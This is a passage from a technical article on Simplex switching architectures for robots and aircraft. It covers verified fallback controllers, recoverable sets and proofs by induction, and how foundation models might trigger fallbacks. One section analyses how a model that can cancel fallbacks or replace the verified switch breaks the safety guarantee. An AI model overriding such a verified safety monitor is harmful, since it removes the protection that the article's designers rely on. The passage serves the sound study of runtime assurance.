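# Simplex switching architectures in which a foundation model triggers the fallback

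## What is a Simplex architecture, and why let a foundation model trigger the switch?

A Simplex architecture is a design for control software in which two controllers share one machine. One is capable but unverified, meaning nobody has proved that it will keep the machine out of danger. The other is simpler, and engineers have verified it for a stated set of conditions. Decision logic, also small enough to verify, normally lets the capable controller run the machine but switches to the simple one while that one can still keep the machine safe. Lui Sha and colleagues developed the design in the 1990s for factories and defense systems. Roboticists have since begun to let foundation models (large models trained on broad data such as text and images from the internet) trigger the switch too, because some dangers don't show up in the positions and speeds that the verified logic uses.

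### The three components

Suppose a delivery drone is landing on the flat roof of an apartment block. The *complex controller* flying it might be a neural network trained to descend quickly in gusty wind with a parcel slung underneath. The *fallback controller* can only stop the drone in the air, fly it at a modest speed to a nearby field and land it. The *switch* receives the drone's measured position and velocity many times a second and passes one controller's command to the motors.

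Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the standard definition. Engineers certify the fallback controller and the switch in advance, and the switch acts when the machine could leave its region of safe operation within the next update period. The complex controller needs no certificate, and it may contain bugs. (Other papers call it the advanced, primary or high-performance controller, and call the fallback the baseline, backup or safety controller.)

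The switch has to act before the drone breaks a limit, because waiting until then is usually too late. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car still satisfies the rule against hitting walls, but no driver could stop it in time. A vehicle approaching an obstacle at speed v, with maximum braking a, needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At distance d, it can therefore avoid the obstacle by braking only if v² ≤ 2ad. A drone that can brake at 4 meters per second squared and is 8 meters from a parapet can stop in time if its speed is at most 8 meters per second. At 9 meters per second, braking alone would not prevent a collision.

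The *recoverable set* is the set of states from which the fallback controller can still keep the robot within its limits. The braking example also illustrates an *invariant set*, a set of states that the machine never leaves once inside, as long as a given controller is running. Under full braking, each meter the drone travels shortens its remaining stopping distance by a meter, so the margin between the available distance and the stopping distance never shrinks.

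The complex controller can even be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system for avoiding ground collisions rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system needed data on the aircraft's motion and the position of the ground, but not on why the pilot had stopped flying. Hobbs and colleagues count this as run time assurance, the wider family that includes Simplex.

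### Where the design came from

The Simplex architecture was originally meant to solve the problem of upgrading control software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose research department had improved a process and demonstrated the gain on a pilot plant. The factory never adopted the improvement because the technician who wrote the control programs had left, and the last attempt to modify the code had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars.

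The usual protection at the time was to run copies of a program on several computers and take the majority's output. But copies share the same design errors, and voting creates what the three engineers call the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the others outvote the improved version. If they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails. Sha and colleagues instead proposed *analytic redundancy*, in which two controllers may give different outputs as long as both satisfy the same requirements, much as an oxygen mask and a pressurized cabin both keep a passenger alive. The test is then whether the physical machine stays within its constraints, which software can monitor directly. In their demonstration, a computer balanced an inverted pendulum, a rod standing on a moving cart, while audience members rewrote the control software and inserted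 bugs.

In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) applied the design to a vapor deposition system used to make semiconductors. Sha (2001) then made it a general principle in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. He questions the widely held belief that diverse software is robust, and proposes using a simple, dependable component to keep a complex one in check.

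Sha illustrates the principle with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, a 2008 position paper. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a fast one. They run the fast one inside a wrapper that lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. When it finishes, a checker goes through the list once to confirm that it is in order. If it is not, or if a timer runs out first, the slow program sorts the list instead. The result is always correct, whatever the fast program does, and Sha notes that a human could take the fast program's place.

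Physical control is harder, because software often cannot check whether a command is correct. Sha argues that it only needs to check that the state after the command will still be within the margin the simple controller can handle. He finds the same idea in the Boeing 777, which has an elaborate controller and a secondary one based on control laws from the older 747. The elaborate controller should keep the aircraft within the secondary controller's stability envelope.

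Neural networks have renewed interest in the Simplex architecture because they are very capable but very hard to verify. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes neural controllers running a rotary pendulum and a small rover, each with a conventional controller as a backup.

### What the classic switch leaves out

Suppose the roof under the landing pad is on fire, but the drone is descending slowly, centered over the pad, in light wind and with plenty of battery. Every value the switch checks is far from its limit, so the complex controller keeps command and lands the drone in the fire.

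In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) use nearly the same case, a quadrotor whose landing zone is covered in burning debris. They call such events semantic failure modes because the danger lies in the context of the task and can arise without violating any precise limit on the robot's state. A *semantic hazard* is therefore a danger that depends on what things are or mean and that the robot's state variables do not represent.

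The burning-roof case differs from both a perception error and a violated state limit, such as a descent that is too fast, which the classic switch exists to prevent. If the vision system places the pad two meters too far left, the switch receives wrong numbers, and the drone may miss the roof. In the burning-roof case, the numbers are right. Sinha and colleagues describe an air taxi that monitors the quality of its own landing-pad estimate and has high confidence that it can land, but would still be landing on a burning building. Some Simplex designs address perception errors, including *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), in which learned and safety components cooperate at the perception layer. But a perception system built to locate roofs, even one that does so perfectly, would still report a flat surface at the expected coordinates when the roof is on fire.

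An engineer could move this boundary by mounting a thermal camera, adding roof temperature to the state variables and forbidding landing above some value. This hazard would then become an ordinary limit. But the list of possible hazards is long. The pad may be icy, or another drone may already be sitting on it. Sinha and colleagues argue that however many classifiers engineers train to spot obstructed landing zones, there may always be kinds of semantic failure that nobody accounted for. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, a dissertation supervised by Sha, had already described this limit for Simplex in general, writing that the design protects only safety properties that the system can monitor, and only against faults that its developers anticipated.

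Much recent work adds to the list. In Nesti and colleagues' experiments, the rover's monitor uses a safety envelope, which can limit speed, position and distance to obstacles. They leave detecting unfamiliar inputs to future work. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing filters mainly cover collisions, drivable areas and the feasibility of the next maneuver, and adds checks on whether the vehicle can still complete its mission. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) comes closer to checking meaning. Its switch compares the path that a driving model predicts with the current navigation command, and passes control to a rule-based planner when the two conflict. These extensions are useful, but each tests a relation that engineers specified in advance, and none of those relations would cover the fire.

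A foundation model is attractive as a trigger because nobody has to list the hazards in advance. Its training data include fires, floods, ice and many stranger things, along with what people say about them. Sinha and colleagues gave GPT-4, now an old model, text descriptions of unusual scenes from an air taxi's flight and asked it to reason step by step about whether each required a fallback. It was right in 90 percent of cases, without any training for the task. That accuracy is impressive for a general-purpose model but far below what engineers expect of a certified switch.

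A foundation model can also be part of the complex controller in a Simplex design. In the research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the models belong to that controller, and a monitor determines whether it may stay in control. The agenda describes this as separating capability from authority. A design with a *semantic trigger*, a learned model whose judgment of the scene can start a fallback, gives that model part of the authority.

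### How a model's output reaches the controls

A trigger can use a foundation model in two ways, and the difference in speed between them matters. The faster way uses an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a model computes from a text or an image. Inputs with similar content get lists that are close together. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists treated as arrows, which equals 1 when the arrows point the same way. If engineers store the embeddings of many ordinary landings, software can flag a new scene whose embedding is far from all of them. On the small onboard computer that Sinha and colleagues tested, computing one embedding took about 0.03 seconds.

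An observation's distance from past experience measures how unfamiliar it is, not how dangerous it is. An airplane on a known flight path may be unusual but pose no threat. An observation can also resemble past experience and still be abnormal. "A swarming flock of birds" is a similar concept to "a flying bird", but only the single bird is part of a normal flight.

The slower way is *generative reasoning*, in which the model generates an answer piece by piece, for instance by going through the objects in the scene before it selects a fallback. Each piece requires more computation, so this takes far longer than computing an embedding. Sinha and colleagues combine the two, using a fast detector to flag odd scenes and a slow reasoner to evaluate them.

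Whatever the model's answer, the drone still needs a flyable path, which Sinha and colleagues compute with *model predictive control* (MPC). At every control step, a planner computes a short trajectory that respects the limits on the drone's state and motors. In their simulation, the trajectory covers four seconds in steps of a tenth of a second. The drone carries out only the first command and measures its state again, and then the planner computes a new trajectory.

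The planner requires fallback trajectories to end in a *safe destination set*, a set of states in which the robot can remain indefinitely, because a four-second plan that could end anywhere would give little assurance of safety afterward. (In control theory this is a *control invariant* set, meaning that some permissible sequence of commands keeps the machine inside it.) The simulated drone had two such sets, a parking lot and an open field. Fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop in the air, can loiter in a safe circle. Hobbs and colleagues point out that small invariant sets are generally much easier to find than large ones, and that a short trajectory that stays within the limits and ends in such a set is enough to show safety for all later time.

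### Two questions

Sha's sorting system is trustworthy because its checker, which tests whether a list is in order, can be proven correct. No comparable proof exists for a learned model that judges whether a roof is a good place to land. If the model misses the fire, the drone keeps descending into it. If the model mistakes a red tarpaulin for a fire, the drone takes the parcel to a field unnecessarily. Verified logic can still check whether the drone is able to reach the field, but not whether it should go there.

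The other question is what the robot does while the model is working. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of robots driven by models that combine vision and language, warns that time spent on diagnosis may cause the collision that the diagnosis was meant to prevent. In the 2024 tests by Sinha and colleagues, GPT-4, queried over a network, took almost 19 seconds on average to reason to an answer. At 2.5 meters per second, about the average speed of their simulated drone, a drone would fly 47 meters in that time.

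## Why does the classic Simplex guarantee hold?

Engineers prove the guarantee by induction. They show that the robot starts in the recoverable set, and that if it is in the set at one control step, it will still be there at the next. At each step the complex controller proposes a command, and the switch uses a model of the robot to predict where that command would lead. If the predicted state is in the recoverable set, the switch sends the command to the robot. Otherwise it sends the fallback controller's command, which keeps the robot in the set because the set is invariant under that controller. Either way, the robot is still in the recoverable set one step later. Every recoverable state satisfies the safety limits, so the robot never violates them.

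Hobbs and colleagues write the rule as a short algorithm. F(x, u) is the state that follows state x under command u, and R is the recoverable set. The switch applies u if F(x, u) is in R and the fallback command otherwise. The proof does not depend on how the complex controller chose u, so engineers can replace that controller without redoing the proof.

R depends on the fallback controller. A fallback that can brake and steer may recover from states in which braking alone would fail. The largest set that any controller could achieve is called the viability kernel, and engineers usually have to use a smaller one. If the set is too small, the system stays safe but the switch interrupts the complex controller more often than necessary. The proof fails if the set includes even a few unrecoverable states. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time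 Reachability*, note that a safe switch is easy to build, since it could always choose the fallback. The hard part is letting the complex controller do as much as possible.

### A robot braking before a wall

Suppose a wheeled robot is driving straight at a wall at 2 m/s. It can brake at 2 m/s² and accelerate at 1 m/s², and the switch checks the robot every 0.1 seconds. Braking to a stop takes 2²/(2 × 2) = 1.0 meter, so the robot is in the recoverable set as long as the wall is more than 1.0 meter away.

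The switch has to act earlier than that because it can't act again for 0.1 seconds. In the worst case, the complex controller accelerates for that whole period, and the robot travels 0.205 meters and reaches 2.1 meters per second. It then needs another 1.1025 meters to stop. The total is 1.3075 meters, so the switch must act at about 1.31 meters.

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved the general rule with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. In their model the robot may always brake, but it may accelerate along a new curve only if its distance d from the nearest obstacle satisfies

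d > v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv),

where v is its speed, b its braking power, A its maximum acceleration and ε the longest time between control decisions. The first term is the plain stopping distance. The second covers the distance traveled before the next decision and the extra braking that the added speed requires. Because the proof treats v, b, A and ε as symbols, it holds for all their values at once, and it covers circular paths as well as straight ones.

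The time between checks has a large effect on the distance at which the switch must act. If the same robot were checked once a second, that distance would be 4.75 meters.

The formula assumes the worst possible command. A switch that examines the actual command, as in the algorithm above, can switch to the fallback a little later. Suppose the robot is 1.25 meters from the wall and the complex controller proposes to keep a steady speed. After 0.1 seconds the robot would be 1.05 meters away and still able to stop, so the switch can pass the command, though it would have to reject full acceleration. At 1.05 meters it must reject a steady speed too, and the fallback stops the robot 5 centimeters from the wall.

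The robot must stay farther from moving obstacles. If a person may walk toward it at up to 1 meter per second, Mitsch and colleagues' rule for moving obstacles raises the distance to about 2.46 meters, because the person can cover 1.15 meters while the robot reacts and brakes. The guarantee is also weaker. It ensures only that the robot will be standing still if the two touch, since no controller can prevent someone from walking into a parked robot. Mitsch and colleagues call this passive safety, and they also prove a stricter version in which the robot leaves the moving obstacle enough room to stop.

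### What the proof assumes

The robot must start in the recoverable set, and its motors must limit the complex controller's commands to a known range. The proof also relies on five further assumptions:

- The model of the robot's motion is correct. If a wet floor cuts the braking power in the example from 2 to 1.5 meters per second squared, a robot that accelerates from 1.3075 meters and brakes at the next check will hit the wall at about 1 meter per second. Hobbs and colleagues state plainly that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real machine deviates from it significantly.
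- Disturbances stay within a stated bound. Engineers can allow for wind or wheel slip by requiring the set to be invariant under every disturbance up to some size, but a stronger gust may still push the robot out.
- The switch knows the robot's state, or knows how large the error can be. If a range sensor may overstate the distance by 0.1 meters, the braking robot has to switch at about 1.41 meters. The F-16 system that rescued the unconscious pilot also monitors its own data, since a faulty navigation unit could otherwise make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.
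- Engineers have verified the fallback controller for every state in the recoverable set, so that it keeps the robot there from any of them.
- The switch runs on time in every cycle, and the fallback's command reaches the motors on time. Without a bound on the control loop, Mitsch and colleagues point out, the robot would not be safe, because its controller might never run.

Violations of the last assumption caused failures in tests by Desai, Ghosh and colleagues in *SOTER* (2018). SOTER is a programming framework that generates the switch from a description of the two controllers. Its switch runs once per period Δ and chooses the fallback if any sequence of commands could take the drone out of the safe region within 2Δ. It looks two periods ahead to give the fallback time to run. If the drone cannot leave the safe region within 2Δ of one check, at least Δ remains at the next check, and the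 fallback runs at least once in that time. For the braking robot, allowing for a second period of acceleration would increase the switching distance from 1.31 to 1.63 meters.

The rule also works for quantities other than position. SOTER's battery module takes the drone's current charge and subtracts the most it could use in two periods. If the remainder would not be enough to land from the greatest height the drone has reached, the fallback lands the drone.

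The team tested the software in 104 hours of simulated flight, covering about 1,500 kilometers. Fallback controllers took over 109 times and avoided a potential failure. The complex controllers were in charge for more than 96 percent of the time. But the drone also crashed 34 times. In every crash the switch had chosen the fallback, but the computer did not run the fallback soon enough. The team had used ordinary operating-system timers and believes that a real-time operating system, which can guarantee when a program runs, would avoid these crashes. The crashes don't contradict the theorem, since they happened when one of its conditions was false. They do show that a correct proof and a correct decision are not enough if the command arrives late. (The same condition fails if the computer running the switch crashes.)

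The protection also slowed the drone. On one short course, the drone took 10 seconds with only the complex controller, which could let it collide, 24 seconds with only the fallback, and 14 seconds with SOTER switching between them.

### How engineers find a recoverable set

A formula describes the recoverable set of a robot braking before a wall. Most machines are more complex, and engineers use three main methods to find their recoverable sets.

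The oldest relies on a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity like energy that always decreases while the fallback controller is running. If the quantity is below some level now, it will stay below it, so all the states below that level form an invariant set. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a weight on a damped spring with position x₁ and velocity x₂, both of which must stay between −1 and 1. The fallback produces an acceleration of −x₁ − x₂. Take

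V = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂².

The derivative of V along the motion is −0.2x₁² − 2x₂², which is negative except when the weight is at rest in the middle. V therefore never increases while the fallback is running, so a weight that starts in the ellipse V ≤ 1 stays there. The ellipse lies inside the permitted square and covers about 69 percent of it. Some states outside the ellipse are also recoverable, and a switch that uses the ellipse will interrupt the complex controller there unnecessarily.

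For linear systems, software can find the ellipse. Engineers write V as xᵀPx, where P is an unknown matrix. If the motion under the fallback is ẋ = Mx, V decreases whenever MᵀP + PM is negative definite, meaning that xᵀ(MᵀP + PM)x is negative for every nonzero state x. This condition is a *linear matrix inequality*, which standard solvers handle efficiently. They can search for the largest ellipse (or, with more variables, ellipsoid) that stays within the limits.

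A Lyapunov function shows that the robot will settle, but not that it is safe. A controller's *region of attraction* is the set of states from which it eventually brings the robot to its target, and a robot in that region may still hit an obstacle on the way. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) therefore bases the switch on a smaller region that excludes states violating a safety limit and must be invariant. The switch predicts one step ahead and chooses the fallback if the robot would leave this smaller region.

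*Reachability analysis* computes every state that a machine could reach from a given starting set, including the effects of disturbances. When run offline, it can trace the irregular shape of a recoverable set much more closely than an ellipse can, but the computation grows quickly with the number of state variables. An online analysis only has to cover the robot's current situation. Musau and colleagues run one on a one-tenth-scale model race car. Their switch computes the positions that the car could reach over a short time under the proposed command, and triggers the fallback if any of them overlap a wall or the predicted positions of another car. They predict those positions by assuming that the other car will keep its speed and direction, so the guarantee doesn't cover a sudden swerve.

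The switch can account for what happens after the look-ahead ends by simulating the fallback from the predicted state and requiring the simulated path to end in a safe destination set. The F-16 system works roughly this way. It projects its own recovery maneuver and starts the maneuver when the projected path meets the terrain plus a buffer. Hobbs and colleagues warn that longer projections are more sensitive to noise and modeling errors. A larger safe destination set shortens the projection, but engineers have to compute that set in advance.

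The third method uses a *barrier function*, h, which is positive inside the recoverable set and zero on its edge. The switch computes the fastest rate at which h could fall under any permitted command, multiplies it by the control period and chooses the fallback if h is smaller than the result. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues derive switching conditions this way for groups of robots in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020).

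For the braking robot, h can be the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. At 2 meters per second under full acceleration, h falls at 3 meters per second, or 0.3 meters in one period. The rule therefore switches 1.3 meters from the wall, 7.5 millimeters closer than the exact switching point. It switches late because the robot speeds up during the period, so h falls faster at the end than at the start. A strict guarantee has to bound how fast h falls over the whole period.

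Groups of robots pose another difficulty, because whether two of them collide depends on the commands of both. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues split each shared constraint into two halves, one for each robot. If each robot satisfies its half, the original constraint holds without any negotiation between them. The split also rules out some pairs of commands that would be safe together even though one robot exceeds its half.

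### Black-Box Simplex

When the dynamics or the limits are nonlinear, there is no direct way to build a trusted fallback controller and switch. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, respond by dropping the requirement that anyone verify the fallback controller in advance. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, machines run by software.) The switch instead stores a complete sequence of commands that it has already checked, and replaces it only with another sequence that passes the same check. Each control step runs as follows:

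1. The complex controller proposes one command.
2. The fallback controller, which may itself be a neural network, builds a sequence that begins with that command and then tries to bring the robot to safety.
3. The switch simulates the sequence. If the sequence is *permanently safe*, meaning that the robot stays within its limits throughout and would do so forever if it kept repeating the last command, the switch stores it in place of the old one. Otherwise it keeps the old one.
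4. The switch sends the first command of the stored sequence to the robot and deletes it from the store, unless it is the only command left, in which case the switch keeps it to use again.

In the earlier example, when the robot is 1.35 meters from the wall, the new sequence is to accelerate for 0.1 seconds and then brake to a stop. The switch accepts this sequence because the robot would stop about 4 centimeters from the wall. The robot accelerates, and at the next step it is 1.145 meters from the wall and moving at 2.1 meters per second. Accelerating for another 0.1 seconds and then braking would take 1.425 meters, so the switch rejects that sequence. The robot instead follows the rest of the previous sequence, which is to brake now, and stops where the simulation predicted.

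The proof is again by induction, but on the stored sequence instead of the recoverable set. The robot starts with a permanently safe sequence, and the switch replaces it only with another permanently safe sequence. If the switch makes no replacement, the rest of the old sequence is still permanently safe. The robot therefore always has a safe sequence to follow, whatever the two controllers produce. This guarantee requires the check to be correct, which still depends on an accurate model of the robot.

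A switch that rejected every new sequence would also satisfy this theorem, so Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues prove a second theorem, which gives three conditions under which the complex controller's command always goes through. Each of its commands must leave the robot recoverable, the fallback must find a safe sequence whenever one exists, and the switch must accept every safe sequence. Real controllers will not fully meet these conditions, but the system remains safe when they fail, though it performs less well.

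The first case study simulates robots that start on a circle and cross to the opposite side. The designers deliberately weakened both controllers by cutting short the optimization that produces their commands. In a run with seven robots, the fallback produced a sequence in which two paths crossed. The switch rejected it and used the sequence stored one step earlier to steer the robots apart. In a harder run with twelve robots, the switch rejected ten sequences, and every robot still reached its target. The closest pair came within 1.724 units of each other, just above the required minimum of 1.7. For seven robots with uncertain positions or outside disturbances, the check took about 2 milliseconds on a laptop.

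The second study simulates groups of F-16s that fly toward the center of a circle at 807 feet per second. The fallback consists of neural networks that compress a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Designers built that system mainly for pairs of aircraft, but the study applies it to larger groups. Black-Box Simplex requires the aircraft to stay 1,500 feet apart.

| Number of aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
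|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, the networks were safe on their own but sent the aircraft on wide detours. Black-Box Simplex changed the direct routes only as much as the 1,500-foot rule required. With fifteen aircraft, the group flew in a pattern like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

These results are strong evidence that the method can make good use of unreliable controllers. They are weaker evidence of how it handles model errors, since the simulated aircraft and the switch's predictions used the same equations. Speed is also a concern. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, and the controllers chose new commands every two seconds, so a single processor simulating fifteen aircraft in turn could look only about seven seconds ahead before the next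 commands were due. A late check does not endanger the aircraft, because the switch keeps using the stored sequence, but with frequent delays the complex controller would rarely be used.

### Safe regions built at runtime

Computing the recoverable set in advance makes the switch fast but cautious, because the set has to cover every situation the robot may meet. Checking at runtime is less cautious but takes more computing. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, October 2026) describes a design that uses both approaches. Engineers compute many safe regions offline, and the switch combines the relevant ones while the robot is driving.

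The test machine is a delivery robot that must stay within 1 meter of a planned path along a sidewalk. How well a fallback controller can return it to the path depends on how sharply the path bends. For each narrow range of curvature, the offline computation divides the robot's possible errors in position and heading into small cells. It keeps a cell if reachability analysis shows that, from anywhere in the cell, the fallback keeps the robot within the 1-meter limit and brings it into a small ellipse around the path where it is known to settle. The computation took about 100 minutes per controller on a laptop.

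While driving, the robot estimates which curvatures it would encounter while recovering. The switch uses the intersection of the regions for those curvatures, which contains the states common to all of them. On a gentle bend it can ignore the regions for hairpin turns, so this intersection is at least as large as a single region that works everywhere.

The design also allows several fallback controllers. A command from the complex controller may pass if at least one fallback could recover from the resulting state. If none could, the one that passed this check at the previous step takes over, so the guarantee holds by the same induction as before. During the recovery, the switch may change to a faster fallback once the robot is inside that fallback's safe region. Jäger and colleagues compared 24 versions of a standard path-following controller and chose a slow one with a larger safe region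 and a fast one with a smaller region.

They first simulated the robot with the same equations as in their proof. In each run, they reversed the complex controller's steering for three seconds. Over 4,000 runs, the robot never strayed more than 0.982 meters from the path. With both fallbacks available, the robot drifted 0.439 meters on average before the switch intervened, compared with 0.406 meters with only the slow fallback and 0.392 meters with only the fast one. Having both fallbacks therefore gives the complex controller slightly more freedom.

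With wheel slip and sensor noise, the switch had to predict further ahead. Predicting one control step ahead, or 0.05 seconds, let the robot stray by up to 3.3 meters in a more realistic simulator and up to 11.4 meters on the physical robot. Ten steps were enough in the simulator, but the physical robot, with both fallbacks available, still exceeded the limit in 3 of 43 interventions. With fifteen steps, or 0.75 seconds, the robot stayed within 0.69 meters in every test.

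The proof covered an idealized robot, so the safe result on the real robot is an experimental finding. The team lengthened the prediction until the violations stopped. They suggest including slip, motor delays and acceleration limits in the offline computation, so that the margin would come from the proof. The guarantee also assumes that the curvature estimate is accurate. On the physical robot, the estimate averages over many points along the path to suppress noise, so it can underestimate a sharp corner and lead the switch to use a region that is too large.

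Over 81,749 decisions, the switch took 0.028 milliseconds on average and at most 4.13 milliseconds, well within the 50-millisecond control period. In a final test, a neural network trained to imitate a human driver steered the robot around an urban track three times, with the switch predicting twelve steps ahead. Jumps in the planned path triggered the fallback at the start and end of the track. Elsewhere, the switch intervened about once per run, and the robot stayed within 0.42 meters of the path.

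## What is still guaranteed when a foundation model decides the switch?

Engineers make two separate claims about a Simplex design with a semantic trigger. The physical claim is that the robot will stay within its modeled limits, such as a minimum distance from a wall. The semantic claim is that it will avoid dangers like the burning roof. Engineers can prove the physical claim for every possible output of the foundation model, provided they connect the model to the switch correctly. Nobody can currently prove the semantic claim, so it has to rest on tests of how often the model is right.

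### Why the two claims need different evidence

The assumptions behind the classic proof don't cover what a scene means, such as whether a fire on the landing pad makes it unsafe to land. They can all hold during a fire, and the proof then correctly implies that the drone will land gently in the right place, even though landing there is dangerous.

A proof of the semantic claim would follow the same steps with a different set of states. Engineers would define the states in which the drone is clear of every semantic hazard and can stay clear by using the fallback, and the switch would check at each step that the next state belongs to that set. A learned trigger cannot supply this check because the error in a foundation model's judgment that a pad is clear has no known limit. The switch can allow for a range sensor's error, which does have a known limit, but if the model mistakes a fire for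 a red tarpaulin, no extra margin will protect the drone.

The semantic claim also requires a stronger assumption about the fallback. The drone must be able to reach the field and land there, which is all the physical claim requires, and the field must be free of hazards such as a crowd.

*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) develops a logic for proving what software guarantees as long as a stated assumption holds throughout a drive. The paper applies it to a car that has to pull over. One controller guarantees that the car avoids collisions and reaches its stopping place, assuming that the surrounding cars keep a constant speed. If one of them changes speed, a simpler controller takes over and guarantees only that the car avoids collisions.

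A drone with a semantic trigger could have a guarantee of the same form. If the trigger recognizes every hazard in time and the fallback suits the hazard, the drone avoids both kinds of danger. Otherwise, it still stays within its physical limits. Software can measure whether another car has changed speed, but it has no comparable way to tell that the trigger has missed a fire.

### Four ways to connect the model

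One way to test a design is to assume that the model's output is arbitrary, whether random or chosen to cause a crash. This assumption covers hallucinations, software bugs and attacks.

| What the model may do | When the complex controller's command goes through | Physical guarantee if the model's output is arbitrary |
|---|---|---|
| Request a fallback | The switch finds the next state recoverable, and the model has made no request | Survives |
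| Replace the switch | The model approves | Lost |
| Cancel a fallback or return control | The switch finds the next state recoverable, or the model overrules it | Lost, unless the switch can veto the model |
| Choose one fallback from an approved list | The switch finds the next state recoverable, and no alarm is active | Survives if verified logic confirms that the chosen fallback still works |

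**Requesting a fallback.** The switch still passes the complex controller's command only if the next state is recoverable, but now the model must also have made no request. The induction from the classic proof still works because a request can only replace that command with the fallback's, which also keeps the robot in the recoverable set. The proof doesn't depend on whether a request was justified, so the guarantee holds for any pattern of requests.

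A foundation model can trigger the fallback at any moment, for instance in the middle of a sharp turn far from any obstacle. A classic switch uses the fallback mainly near the edge of the recoverable set, so a fault in the fallback that appears only in other states might go unnoticed for a long time. The proof always assumed that the fallback works from every recoverable state, and engineers now have a practical reason to test it in all of them.

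The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the robot will finish its task. A model that always requests the fallback would send every parcel to the field. One that kept reversing its decision could have the drone flying back and forth between the roof and the field until its battery ran low. The drone will still land in time if the recoverable set takes battery charge into account, as SOTER's battery module does, but the proof doesn't cover this case if engineers left charge out.

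**Replacing the switch.** *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) uses a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error, as the decision logic. Suppose such a switch controls the braking robot from the previous section, which needs 1.0 meter to stop from 2 meters per second. If the switch lets the robot continue at that speed when the wall is 1.0 meter away, the robot will hit the wall, because no other component checks the decision. Training can make such an error rare, but the proof no longer applies.

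In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), the complex controller is a neural network that an added module can retrain. A pre-certified switch still checks the network's commands, so the physical guarantee holds however the network changes. Engineers who want a foundation model to make most of the decisions can get the same protection by placing a verified switch after it. The model can then only request fallbacks, because its approval is no longer sufficient.

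**Canceling a fallback or returning control.** The physical guarantee is lost if a model can overrule the verified switch and cancel a fallback. A range sensor may report steam as a solid obstacle, and a vision-language model might recognize the mistake, but the same model could also cancel the fallback when the obstacle is a wall.

Returning control after a semantic alarm preserves the physical guarantee if the switch still checks every later command and can override it. Classic designs return control only with some margin. For their rotary pendulum, Nesti and colleagues use an instability index that equals 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable set. The switch calls the fallback when the index reaches 1 and returns control only when it has fallen below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching back and forth. In the design by Eberhart and colleagues, the switch likewise returns control only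 when its safety condition holds robustly.

A fire has no such index. Smoke may drift away from the camera for a few seconds, and if the model then reports a clear pad, the landing would restart. The cautious solution is to keep a semantic fallback in force until a person ends it. Nesti and colleagues' rover does this for its emergency stop, which an operator must acknowledge before the neural network can drive again. However, a person must then spend time on every false alarm.

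**Choosing from an approved list.** *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built for a small autonomous boat in a harbor. After an alarm, software draws short straight paths on the camera image and discards those that leave the water or pass within 40 pixels of anything that isn't water. It numbers up to 15 of the remaining paths, and a vision-language model picks one, or picks 0 to hold position. The boat follows the path at 1 knot until the alarm clears or a remote operator takes over with a joystick.

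Most kinds of arbitrary output are harmless. If the model returns text in the wrong format, the boat holds position and alerts the operator. But a valid number can still be a bad choice, because the approved list limits what the boat can hit but doesn't stop it from approaching a hazard. In simulated movements on ten harbor scenes with fires, the permitted path closest to the boat's current course brought it about 4 meters closer to the fire on average.

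Such a list preserves the physical guarantee only if the check that approves the options is trustworthy. In this boat, the check depends on another neural network, which separates water from everything else, and on a margin set in pixels, which covers less distance near the boat than far from it. Christensen and colleagues call the system a proof of concept and suggest adding range sensors.

The chosen fallback must also still work when the model's answer arrives. In five trials on the water, the model took about 30 seconds to answer. The design assumes that the boat starts from rest, and it fixes the paths to points on the map so they don't shift while the model is running. A drone in flight would have moved before the model answered, so verified logic would have to recheck the choice before starting it and keep a default available in case the choice no longer worked.

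### How semantic errors add up

The physical claim is proven, which leaves the probability that the drone still ends up in a semantic hazard. This can happen in four ways. The percentages below are invented for illustration, and each is a share of the flights that meet a hazard.

| Failure | Example | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|---|
| Missed alarm (M) | The model takes the fire for a tarpaulin | 2% |
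| Late alarm (L) | The model recognizes the fire when the drone can no longer leave | 1% |
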